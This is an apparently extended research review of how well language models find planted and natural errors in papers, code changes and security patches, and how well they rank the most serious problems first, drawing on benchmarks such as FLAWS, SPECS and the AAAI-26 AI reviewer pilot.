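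One of the papers studies reviewers who collude to get assigned to one another's submissions. A conference scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, and reviewers can bid for the papers they want. A bid doubles the score in the original method but adds only 0.1 in the altered version. For a pair with a typical text similarity of 0.52, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula, but only to 0.36 under the altered one. Bids now have much less influence, so the stated method no longer supports the paper's claim that colluders can obtain up to 30 per cent of the papers they want.

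Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four passages from this paper and missed the formula. Grok 4 returned it sixth. Both models put the same passage first, about having to reconstruct missing data on who wrote what. This is a real weakness of the original paper, and it is debatable whether it is worse than the planted error, but the benchmark counts putting it first as a miss.

The table gives the percentage of all 713 papers in which each model's first passages included the planted error.

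| Model | First 1 | First 3 | First 6 | Up to 10 | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 30.0 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 20.1 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 3.8 |

When DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini listed the planted error, they put it first only about 1.3 times as often as a random order would. For GPT 5 and Grok 4, the ratio was nearly 2. Since several passages could match the same error, the first three models may have ordered problems no better than chance.

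On the stories, models limited to one sentence reached three quarters of the score of the best lists, but on FLAWS, GPT 5's first passage earned less than a quarter of the score of its full list. A long paper gives models far more complaints to choose from than a story does, and many of them are reasonable.

A model scored a hit if it identified the right passage, so it could get credit for quoting a faulty formula without saying what was wrong with it. The filter for easy errors, by contrast, lowered scores. Xi and colleagues found that it removed trivial mathematical mistakes, direct contradictions, plainly infeasible methods and violations of well-known principles. Some of those would be critical flaws in a real paper. The low scores therefore apply to subtle errors, and a model may do much better on critical flaws that are easier to see.

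Detection rates also depended on which model had planted the errors. GPT 5 found 44.0 per cent of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted but only 30.9 per cent of its own, and the other four models also did worse on GPT 5's errors.

### Newer models find more

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and required a reviewer to quote the faulty passage and explain the error. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of the errors. OpenAIReview, a program that has the model check a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, raised this to 71.6 per cent. The errors were filtered less strictly than those in FLAWS, so the rise from 39.1 per cent overstates the progress.

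GPT-5.5 was generally better at finding the more consequential kinds of error. With OpenAIReview, it caught 85.2 per cent of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83.3 per cent of false claims, but only 47.3 per cent of small changes to formulas and numbers. This is encouraging, although the categories describe the type of error and not how much harm it does.

An ordinary review may omit errors that the model could have found. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report on each of their machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned 11.1 per cent of the planted errors. With 978 lines of instructions, it found 51.1 per cent. The share for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 43.9 to 72.2 per cent. Some of the planted errors were typos, which a good referee might leave out of a report, but the models also found many more of the errors in mathematics and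 numbers.

Systems built on weaker models still miss most planted errors in free-form reviews. *ProReviewer* reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. Its own system, which runs on a small model, did best, mentioning the error in 27 per cent of the papers. A rival system running on a model about fifty times larger mentioned it in 21 per cent.

Most of these results concern recall and don't show where in the review the error appeared. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments per paper on the papers used for another part of their study. In a review of that length, the planted error could appear anywhere from the first comment to the last.

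Two other systems in that study, 'coarse and Reviewer3, show only about five to ten high-priority comments per paper and found at most 26.5 per cent of the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recall undervalues such systems because they are designed to be selective. Selectivity probably doesn't fully explain their low recall, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt caught 31.0 per cent while averaging about four comments per paper, roughly half as many as Reviewer3. If the short lists had contained the most serious problems, errors planted to be substantive should have appeared on them more often.

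### A test in which the worst flaw came first

One recent experiment did record the order, although the model was auditing prediction software rather than text. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight programs to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted fault, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could enter invented patients and see the predictions, but not the program's workings.

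GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those 69. The runs that found it listed a median of four problems, so random ordering would almost never produce this result. The ordering is much better than any in FLAWS.

The problems were also much easier to prioritise than weaknesses in an essay, because GPT-6 Astra could measure how much each irregularity changed the predicted risk. An essay offers no comparable measurement of the harm each weakness does. Most planted flaws shifted the log-odds, the scale on which these programs score risk, by about 1 or more. Most of the other problems it reported were small steps in the predictions, and the median shift among the hundreds below the researchers' threshold was 0.15. Sorting by size would have put the planted flaw first almost every time. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for. The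 only planted flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The first problem listed was also less informative when the program had no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered programs, and the first problem passed the researchers' check in only 6 of those 21. The lists were also longer, averaging 17.3 problems compared with 10.0 for the flawed copies. An author who sees only the top item can't tell whether it is serious or just the largest of many minor problems.

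Newer models have clearly become better at finding planted errors in texts, but it is still uncertain whether their correct comments also address the most important problems. Public use of OpenAIReview suggests that some do not. Nguyen and colleagues collected 690 votes on comments written with Claude Opus 4.6, of which 407 were positive. A model judge attributed 49 of the 283 negative votes to trivial nitpicks and 109 to comments about problems that did not exist. Users voted on only 2.5 per cent of the comments, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

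### Things that are missing

Newer tests have found the same difficulty with deleted sentences. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers. All seven that they missed were omissions. In one case, the researcher had removed a paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the paper's authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

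*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) compares the two kinds of fault in short texts that estimate the effects of climate policies. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, detected 86 to 91 per cent of flaws that were present in the text but only 45 per cent of those created by deleting something. It usually responded to a deletion by declining to judge, which is better than approving the text but doesn't tell the author what to add.

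To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what a sound paper would contain, because there is no faulty sentence to quote. Many critical flaws are omissions. For example, a missing control group can invalidate a study in which every sentence is accurate. Current models notice some omissions, and one AI comment quoted by Nguyen and colleagues objects that a table reports no measure of variability. But a benchmark that plants faults only by rewriting sentences will probably overstate how well models find critical flaws.

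### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted error leaves traces that a natural one may lack. When someone alters a formula, the results elsewhere in the paper still come from the old one, and a careful reader can notice the mismatch. An author who has misunderstood a method from the start is likely to make the same mistake in both the analysis and the conclusions, leaving no such mismatch, as in the sleep summary. Xi and colleagues tried to reduce mismatches by letting the model that inserted the errors change several passages for a single error.

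Language models also write most of the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be easy for other language models to notice, so recall could overstate performance on the errors experts care about. They checked 40 of their errors by hand and judged 33 valid, but this does not show that the errors are typical.

Some serious weaknesses of a paper as a whole, such as a lack of novelty, are hard to plant by rewriting a paragraph. In the same study, people wrote 39 per cent of all the comments that the researchers compared but 80 per cent of those about a paper as a whole. A model could therefore do well on planted errors but miss the reason an editor would reject the paper.

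The planted fault may not be the worst one either, as the paper on colluding reviewers showed. In StoryFeedback, GPT-4's suggestions scored 0.757 for fixing what raters saw as the biggest problem but 0.593 for undoing the planted fault. The scoring rules differ slightly, but some of the gap probably comes from stories in which raters saw a different problem as the biggest.

Little evidence comes from natural flaws, apart from the pool on which Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues measured critical recall. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several models a published paper on recognising gestures for drone rescue, in which the training and test data were not independent. Every model identified this as the reason for the paper's high reported accuracy. The flaw was natural and critical, but it is one of the best-known mistakes in machine learning, and a test on one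 paper provides little evidence about rarer ones.

Planted faults can also help separate finding a fault from judging how serious it is. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which a model compares two short, nearly identical experiment designs and picks the sounder one. The model has little to search through, so the difficulty is mostly in judging how much the difference matters.

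## Choosing among problems the model has already found

Researchers can ask a model for one comment and then for a list to tell whether it missed a serious problem or found it and reported something else. If the problem is on the list but isn't the single comment, the model was able to find it but reported a different one.

In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 1,438 changes to open-source programs written in Go. Each change was a block of at most 20 lines that was revised after a human reviewer commented on it. The model was DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024. Both prompts gave it the same checklist of possible problems, from faulty logic to badly named variables. One prompt asked for "the single most significant issue", defined as the one most urgent or most valuable to fix. The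 other asked for every issue, ranked by urgency or value.

### Scoring a comment by the edit it leads to

Two reviewers can describe the same problem in very different words, so Sun and colleagues scored comments by their effect on the code. They gave CodeReviewer, an older model trained for code review, each comment and the code it referred to, and the model rewrote the code to address the comment. A comment was a refinement match if the rewritten code was identical to the version that followed the human's comment. A list of comments counted as a match if any comment on it matched.

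| Source of the comments | Average number of comments | Refinement match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, single issue | 1.0 | 17.15% |
| DeepSeek-V3, list | 3.1 | 21.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3, single issue, with extra code for context | 1.0 | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, list, with extra code for context | 4.1 | 25.59% |
| Both lists merged | 7.2 | 28.00% |
| Human reviewer | 1.0 | 36.09% |

The test is strict. In one change, the human reviewer wanted a field to have a name tag. Several of the model's lists made the same point, but only the one that gave the exact name, "entry_points", matched. Even when given the human reviewers' own comments, CodeReviewer reproduced the human edit in only 36.09 per cent of cases. The merged list's score of 28 per cent is therefore much better than it looks, although the list had about seven attempts at each change to the human reviewer's one.

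### An outdated version number

One of the changes added the function DeleteBuildOrFail to a set of testing tools. The function used v1alpha1, an older version of a programming interface, and the human reviewer asked, "Shouldn't this be V1beta1?"

When DeepSeek-V3 had to name a single issue, it suggested checking that the build existed before deleting it. Its list included the same suggestion and one other, to word the error message like those in similar functions. Neither reply mentioned the version. The right comment wasn't on the list, so ranking did not cause this failure. The model had seen only the changed lines, and nothing in them shows that v1alpha1 is out of date.

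Sun and colleagues then gave the model more code to read, including similar passages from other files changed at the same time. One of these files contained the matching function for creating builds, which used v1beta1. The model now made three comments. The first was about the format of the error message, the second recommended the newer version, and the third suggested a log message. The extra code enabled the model to find the flaw, but the model still ranked it below a remark about wording.

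More context did not always help. In a change to a program called Kiali, the human reviewer noticed that a function received "http" instead of "tls". DeepSeek-V3 caught this when given similar code that made the contrast obvious. When Sun and colleagues added definitions and uses of the names in the changed lines, the model stopped reporting the bug. Across all the changes, adding this third kind of context to the best combination of two lowered the number of matches from 368 to about 358.

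Sun and colleagues merged the lists written with and without context because each kind of prompt caught problems that the other missed.

### How much ranking matters

The merged list's score of 28.00 per cent applies only if the programmer reads all the comments and recognises the right one. The list's first comment alone matched in 18.96 per cent of changes, so when the list contained a match, the match came first about two thirds of the time.

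Poor ranking explains only some of the other cases. The merged list puts all the comments written with context ahead of those written without it, so a comment written without context can't come first, however highly the model ranked it. In about 35 changes, only the comments written without context included a match. In another 95 or so, the comments written with context included a match, but the model had ranked it below first.

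On its own, the list written with context averaged 4.1 comments. When at least one comment matched, the first one did 74 per cent of the time. If each list had only one matching comment, a random order would put it first roughly 25 per cent of the time. The ranking is much better than chance by Sun and colleagues' own measure, though they advise programmers "do not trust the model's ranking".

Some of that 74 per cent may have little to do with ranking. If a mistake is obvious, CodeReviewer might correct it regardless of the comment. Every comment on the list, including the first, would then match. Running the test with blank comments would show how often this happens.

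Asking for a list barely changed the model's first choice. With the same context, the forced single pick matched about 18.3 per cent of changes and the first comment on the list matched 18.96 per cent, a difference of about nine changes out of 1,438. The list scored higher mainly because it offered more candidates. When Sun and colleagues combined two single picks, one made with context and one without, the pair matched 310 changes, almost as many as the 314 matched by the list of about three comments written without context. Rashkin and colleagues found the same advantage for lists over single sentences when they tested feedback on stories.

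The later comments on the merged list added little. The second and third raised the score by 5.3 percentage points, and the remaining four or so raised it by another 3.7.

Perfect ranking would have raised the first comment's score from 18.96 to 28.00 per cent without the model finding any new problems. This would be a large improvement, but none of the model's comments matched in the other 72 per cent of changes, or about 1,035. In at least 516 of these, the human reviewer's comment didn't produce the right edit either, so the scoring method accounts for many of the failures.

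### Re-ranking and pruning

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of improving the merged list. The first uses a method from *DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024). A language model scores each comment on qualities such as readability, relevance and clarity of explanation, then uses reasoning to reorder the comments.

The second method, pruning, judges comments by the edits they lead to, not by how they are written. CodeReviewer makes the edit that each comment seems to call for. If the code doesn't change, pruning drops the comment. If two comments lead to the same edit, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. The remaining comments stay in their original order.

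| Merged list | First comment matches | Match in first three | Match in first five | Match anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 18.96% | 24.29% | 26.70% | 28.00% |
| Re-ranked by a model | 18.03% | 23.39% | 26.15% | 28.00% |
| Pruned by simulated edits | 20.69% | 27.11% | 28.48% | 28.60% |

Re-ranking made the order slightly worse. Pruning improved it and shortened the average list from 7.2 comments to 3.4. The percentages for pruning slightly overstate its benefit because they exclude 30 changes for which pruning left no comments. Over all 1,438 changes, the first comment after pruning matched in 20.3 per cent, a gain of 1.3 points.

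In the version-number example, pruning worked well. Two of the five comments on the merged list said that the error message should be consistent with others, but neither said how to change it. CodeReviewer didn't change the code in response to either, so pruning removed both, and the recommendation to use v1beta1 moved into first place.

Sun and colleagues think that re-ranking failed because it judges the quality of the comment rather than the priority of the issue. Language models already write readable and specific comments, so scoring comments on those qualities barely separates the important ones from the trivial ones. A simulated edit at least shows whether a comment would lead to a change.

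This explanation is plausible, because none of the nine criteria that Lu and colleagues list measures how much harm a problem would do, and a well-explained nitpick could score well on most of them. The experiment therefore shows that ranking comments by quality doesn't help, but it didn't test how well a model would re-rank the same comments by severity if asked to.

Re-ranking has worked better elsewhere. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) compares two rankings of generated issues in 13 software projects, one by a language model and one by fixed rules. The model's top choice scored higher in five projects, lower in two and the same in six. The two losses were large, though, and in one project the score for the top choice fell from 0.70 to 0.10.

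Pruning also had an unfair advantage over re-ranking, because CodeReviewer both pruned the comments and scored them. A comment that leads CodeReviewer to make no edit can't match the human's edit. When two comments lead to the same edit, removing the lower-ranked one can't lose a match. Pruning therefore couldn't lower the number of matches at any cut-off, but re-ranking could. A fairer comparison would score the comments with a different model or have programmers make the edits.

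An edit made in response to a comment is also weak evidence that the comment has substance. In a change to the database program Dolt, the human reviewer said that the code should still check for an error. Without extra context, DeepSeek-V3 ranked this point first. With context, it wrote four comments that merely justified the new code. The merged list put the useful comment fifth, after those four. Pruning moved it up only to third, because CodeReviewer had edited the code in response to two of the four empty comments.

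Pruning by edits could discard the most serious comment. A comment such as "This whole approach will lose data" may not give CodeReviewer a specific change to make in a 20-line block, while a request to rename a variable is easy to carry out.

### When the human's choice is a nitpick

The main objection to refinement match is that it measures agreement with a human reviewer, who may not have picked the worst problem. In one change, a programmer had added a constant called _defaultListEntriesPageSize. The human reviewer objected to the leading underscore, which breaks a Go naming convention. DeepSeek-V3 suggested adding a note to explain what the constant was for, both as its single pick and as the first comment on its list. The second comment on the list was about the underscore.

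Both suggestions here are minor, and a reasonable programmer could prefer either, although Sun and colleagues present this as a case in which the single pick hid the right comment. The model's first choice counted as a miss even though the model hadn't passed over anything serious. In the Kiali example, the human had identified a real bug and leaving it out was a failure, but refinement match counts the two cases equally.

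The human comments are also uneven in quality. Lu and colleagues examined 100 comments from each of two widely used collections, including the one from which Sun and colleagues drew their changes. They judged fewer than 10 per cent to be good examples for automated review to follow. In the sample from the collection Sun and colleagues used, only 39 per cent of comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement to the code. Others asked questions like "why do we need this", which can start a useful conversation but tell a programmer little on their own. Sun and colleagues' comments are probably better on average, because each one was followed by a revision.

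That requirement creates a different bias, towards problems that a short local edit can fix, many of which are minor. If a reviewer's objection was so serious that the programmer abandoned the change, there is no revised code to compare, so the case can't be in the data. Problems that programmers fixed somewhere else are also excluded.

Sun and colleagues found that 97 of 100 human comments they sampled dealt with a single issue. This makes the human comment a natural comparison for the model's single pick, but the reviewer may have chosen that issue because it was the worst, the first they noticed, or the only one they saw. The results would be more informative about severity if they were reported separately for the two halves of the prompt's checklist, since one half covers faults that could make a program misbehave and the other covers faults that make it harder to maintain.

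### Newer models and real security flaws

A test with newer models avoids much of this problem by using flaws that are known to matter. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real changes to widely used software, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a security flaw that was later reported and fixed, and a few were attempted repairs that left a flaw in place. For most of the 265 changes, the team confirmed the flaw by running an input that triggered it in the changed code but not in the repaired version.

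Eight models reviewed the changes without being told what was wrong. A finding counted only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it explained the cause of the flaw. The judge did not always record which finding it had counted, so the share of changes in which the first finding was correct can only be given as a range. The table shows the four best models and an older one.

| Model | Found the flaw | First finding was the flaw | Average number of findings |
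|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46.4–55.5% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 44.9–57.0% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 49.8–58.1% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47.2–55.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 43.8–46.4% | 1.7 |

Across all eight models, when a report listed several findings including the known flaw, the flaw came first 59.2 per cent of the time and among the first two 83.4 per cent of the time. A random order would have put it first 33.1 per cent of the time. Current models therefore order security findings clearly better than chance, but a programmer who reads only the first finding would still miss many flaws that the model correctly explained later in the report.

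These figures may understate how well the models can rank. The instructions, as Yang and colleagues summarise them, ask for every plausible security failure but don't ask for the worst one first, so some models may have listed flaws in the order they found them. A change can also contain a second flaw as serious as the known one. On the other hand, the judge saw the findings in order and may have been inclined to credit an early one.

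Newer models have improved more at finding flaws than at putting them first. The share of changes in which the model found the flaw was 20.4 percentage points higher for GPT-6 sol than for GPT-5.6 sol. The share in which its first finding was correct was at most 13.2 points higher, even if every uncertain case is resolved in GPT-6 sol's favour. At least a third of the improvement therefore came from reports that listed the flaw second or lower.

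A more thorough search had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside a program Anthropic designed for security reviews. On the 260 changes it completed, the program raised the share of flaws found from 73.8 to 81.5 per cent and the average number of findings from 2.5 to 8.4. The upper limit for a correct first finding stayed at 54.6 per cent. The program found six flaws that none of the eight models had found in an ordinary review, but each was in a report of 14 to 32 findings.

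Models can also identify the right fact but underestimate its seriousness. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program would later release. Using memory after its release can crash a program or let an attacker take control of it. GLM 5.3 identified that the request depended on memory belonging to the connection, but called this a memory leak and a possible future hazard. The judge counted this as a miss. In 68 per cent of all misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. Better ranking would not have helped in these cases, because the correct diagnosis wasn't in the report.

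The seriousness of a bug may affect whether a model finds it at all. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested review systems on 174 changes to Python programs, each with one known bug. When GPT-5.2 could criticise and revise its own review, it found 45.8 per cent of the high-severity bugs and 27.0 per cent of the medium ones. GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap, but two smaller open models showed no clear difference. A language model had assigned the severity labels, and severe bugs may just be easier to see. Still, a list from one of the better models probably over-represents serious problems before anyone ranks it.

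### Problems found and then left out

A system that writes a review in stages can lose a problem between its notes and the final text, as the automated reviewer in *ProReviewer* sometimes did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, by the makers of the AI reviewer used at the AAAI-26 conference, measured this with a benchmark called SPECS. They planted 783 errors of five kinds in 120 published papers. The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5, read each paper in five stages, one for each kind of error. It then drafted a review from its notes, criticised the draft and wrote a final version.

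The table compares the share of errors caught by the stage designed for them with the share mentioned in the final review. The last column comes from a separate check, in which two people judged whether each error in a small random sample of the planted errors was worth raising in a review.

| Kind of error | Caught by its own stage | In the final review | Both people thought it worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
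| Story (the problem and the main claims) | 66.7% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 52.0% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 67.3% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 53.3% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |

"Significance" here refers to how much the paper contributes beyond earlier work, not to how serious the error is. Of the 154 significance errors, the stage designed for them caught 82, but the final review mentioned only 69. A single prompt asking for a review caught 40, so the staged system still did much better.

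The system may have found and then left out more than 13 errors. The final review drew on the notes from all five stages, so it could lose an error caught in the significance stage and gain one caught in another. For the same reason, errors could also have been lost in the other four rows, even though the numbers there rose. Counting the errors that appear in any stage's notes but not in the final review would give the actual number left out.

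Leaving out a problem is sometimes the right choice. The two people agreed that only three of the seven significance errors they checked were worth raising, so the final review may have dropped mostly minor ones. But they also thought only three of the seven presentation errors were worth raising, and the final review mentioned more presentation errors than the presentation stage had caught. If the system had been dropping errors because they were minor, it should have mentioned fewer presentation errors too. Samples of seven are too small to settle the matter.

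Another possible reason is that the system was told to check its own draft for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations. Complaints about a paper's significance often depend on other papers found through web searches, so they may be easier to challenge than complaints about an equation on the page. A reviewer that removes whatever it can't fully support will make fewer false accusations, but it may also remove the objection that matters most to an editor. The scoring could also have contributed, because the judge required the review to identify the specific error and would have counted an objection reduced to a general remark about novelty as a miss.

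## Judging how serious a problem is: evidence from peer review

Some journals and conferences publish their referees' reports, so researchers can compare a model's criticisms of a paper with those of experts. Researchers first counted how often the two agreed. More recently, they have asked scientists how much each comment matters.

### Agreement with the opening of human reviews

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR. They then used GPT-4 to extract the criticisms from its reviews and the human ones, and to match those that made the same point. On the Nature papers, about 31 per cent of GPT-4's comments matched a comment by a given human reviewer. The overlap between two human reviewers was about 29 per cent.

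Referees often open with their main concerns, so Liang and colleagues treated a comment's position in the human review as a rough sign of its importance. They divided each human review of a Nature paper into quarters. GPT-4 had raised 21.23 per cent of the comments in the first quarter and 16.74 per cent of those in the second, and the share kept falling after that. It had raised 11.39 per cent of the points made by a single reviewer, but 31.67 per cent of those made by three or more. They concluded that GPT-4 tends to agree with people about which issues are major.

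The quarters are quarters of the human review, and a point counted as a match wherever it appeared on GPT-4's list, so the result doesn't test GPT-4's own ordering. If a referee had opened a review of the sleep summary with the unsupported recommendation, and GPT-4 had mentioned it last, after the title and the spelling, it would still have counted as a match in the first quarter.

GPT-4 also missed nearly four fifths of the earliest comments, and the ones it did raise may have been easier to match for reasons unrelated to seriousness. Some referees follow the order of the manuscript, and GPT-4 read only the first 6,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each paper, about half of an average Nature paper, so it was unlikely to match comments on later pages. This can't be the whole explanation, since the average ICLR paper fitted within the limit and the ICLR reviews showed the same trend.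 Opening comments may also be more general than later ones, which would make them easier to match.

### What authors and reviewers thought of the AAAI-26 reviews

The AAAI-26 pilot produced one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, for less than a dollar each. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports a voluntary survey of authors and reviewers, who gave 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "This review overemphasized minor issues" on a scale from −2 to 2.

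AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
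| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The reviews were therefore better at finding errors and worse at keeping small ones in proportion. Written comments from 320 respondents give the same impression. The most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the five most common. One author wrote that the review raised almost all the necessary concerns but leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization", and added that remarks on formatting help little when a paper still needs major revision.

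*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes the length of the reviews as easy to fix with tighter limits on output. A limit would shorten them, but the system would then have to decide what to cut, which takes the judgement of significance that respondents found weak.

The survey has a self-selection problem, as the paper acknowledges. Authors returned 575 responses about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5 per cent of the papers, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also knew which reviews were written by AI.

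Authors also gave a smaller share of the responses about AI reviews (29 per cent) than about human reviews (65 per cent), and the overall averages pool authors with reviewers. If authors rated every review half a point more harshly than reviewers did, this alone would make AI reviews appear 0.18 points better on each criterion. That bias would hide part of the AI reviews' overemphasis of minor issues, so the real gap could be wider than 0.38 points.

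### Forty-five scientists rate the comments

A survey of whole reviews can't show which comments were trivial. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists individually assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals, which took them 469 hours. Each scientist worked on papers close to their own field. About a third of the criticisms came from three AI reviewers, and the rest came from the journals' own referees. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all models from late 2025, and could search the web and open each paper's supplementary files and code.

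The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated each correct criticism as significant, marginal (a typo, for instance), or too minor to include in the review. If they rated it significant or marginal, they also judged whether the reviewer had supported it well enough. For each paper, they named the best and the worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significant, among correct comments | Better left out, among correct comments | Correct, significant and well supported |
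|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 94% | 53% | 16% | 48% |
| Worst human | 86% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 68% | 8% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 65% | 9% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 83% | 66% | 7% | 51% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct comments were significant, and the share that were trivial was only about half the human's. This seems to contradict the complaints about nitpicking at AAAI-26.

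The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues told the models to write at most five comments, include only significant issues and put the most significant first. The journals' referees had no such limit and averaged 8.8 comments, with 72 in the longest review. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the models, but it seems more likely to have helped them, since a reviewer limited to five comments will drop the weakest. It would have been fairer to compare the models' comments with each referee's five most serious ones.

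The study's data could also be used to test ordering directly, because the models ranked their comments and experts then rated each one. But the results in the table are averages over whole reviews, so they don't show whether a model's first comment was more significant than its fifth.

When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 per cent of the time but on its level of significance only 60 per cent of the time. When an AI reviewer seems to misjudge severity in a single case, the reason may therefore often be a difference of opinion between experts, so the averages are more reliable than single cases.

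### A correct comment with the wrong weight

The scientists could also add comments in their own words, and 260 of these described a weakness of the AI reviews. The largest group, 54 comments, was about requests that ignored what is normal in the field. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Kim and colleagues describe the common fault as criticism that is accurate in content but wrong in severity.

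In a review of a particle physics paper based on an experiment at CERN, GPT-5.2 wrote that nobody outside the team could reproduce the result because the paper did not publish the fixed parameters of its statistical fit. The expert agreed that the parameters were missing but called the comment "irrelevant" for this paper, explaining that CERN keeps such information internally and that authors there are not expected to publish it. In a field where researchers routinely share such parameters, the same comment might have been a fair request for revision.

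A misreading can also make a problem seem more serious than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, which would have been a serious flaw, but the paper described the correction in seven lines and an equation. The experts reported 37 cases in which an AI reviewer said something was missing although the paper contained it. Being better at judging seriousness wouldn't prevent these errors, because the problem, if real, would have been as serious as the reviewer thought.

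Because the comments were optional, these counts show which faults the experts chose to mention, not how often the faults occurred. The counts are compatible with the high ratings in the table, since a request can be worth making, and even count as significant, when the review exaggerates the consequences of ignoring it.

The AI reviewers also tended to repeat one another. When Kim and colleagues paired comments on the same paper by two AI models, both comments made the same criticism in 21 per cent of the pairs, compared with 3 per cent for two human referees. The same complaint in three AI reviews may therefore reflect only a tendency the models share, though an author or editor may take the repetition as a sign of importance.

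Agreement with people was much lower. One AI reviewer raised 27 per cent of a given human referee's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26 per cent). Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as 83 per cent of the human criticisms but made the same criticism in only 46 per cent of cases. They raised 59 per cent of the human comments that experts had rated correct, significant and well supported. Because experts judged importance directly, this is better evidence than Liang and colleagues' results by quarter that models notice important problems more often than unimportant ones.

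### Which problems models emphasise

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared the weaknesses that people and models raise repeatedly. They collected reviews that human referees, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, and sorted the weaknesses into 14 themes by similarity of wording. The models complained more often than people did that a paper had not compared its method with enough existing ones, and less often that it had not analysed how much computation the method needs.

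These are differences in frequency. A missing comparison can invalidate a paper's main claim or be a formality, and the themes don't distinguish the two cases. The ratings that came with the reviews give a little more evidence about judgement. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated the papers chosen for talks higher than those chosen for posters. Human referees did, although this comparison favours them because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions.

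Models also criticise a paper's novelty less than people do. In Liang and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 did so less than a tenth as often as human reviewers, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds that human reviewers still criticise novelty more heavily than newer models do. This matters because a lack of novelty can be the main reason for rejecting a paper.

The extra minor points seem to be mostly requests for further experiments, statistical checks and technical details rather than comments on prose. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model tested raised writing quality as a weakness less often than human reviewers did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. An author may find these requests harder to dismiss than a remark about style, and they usually take much longer to satisfy.

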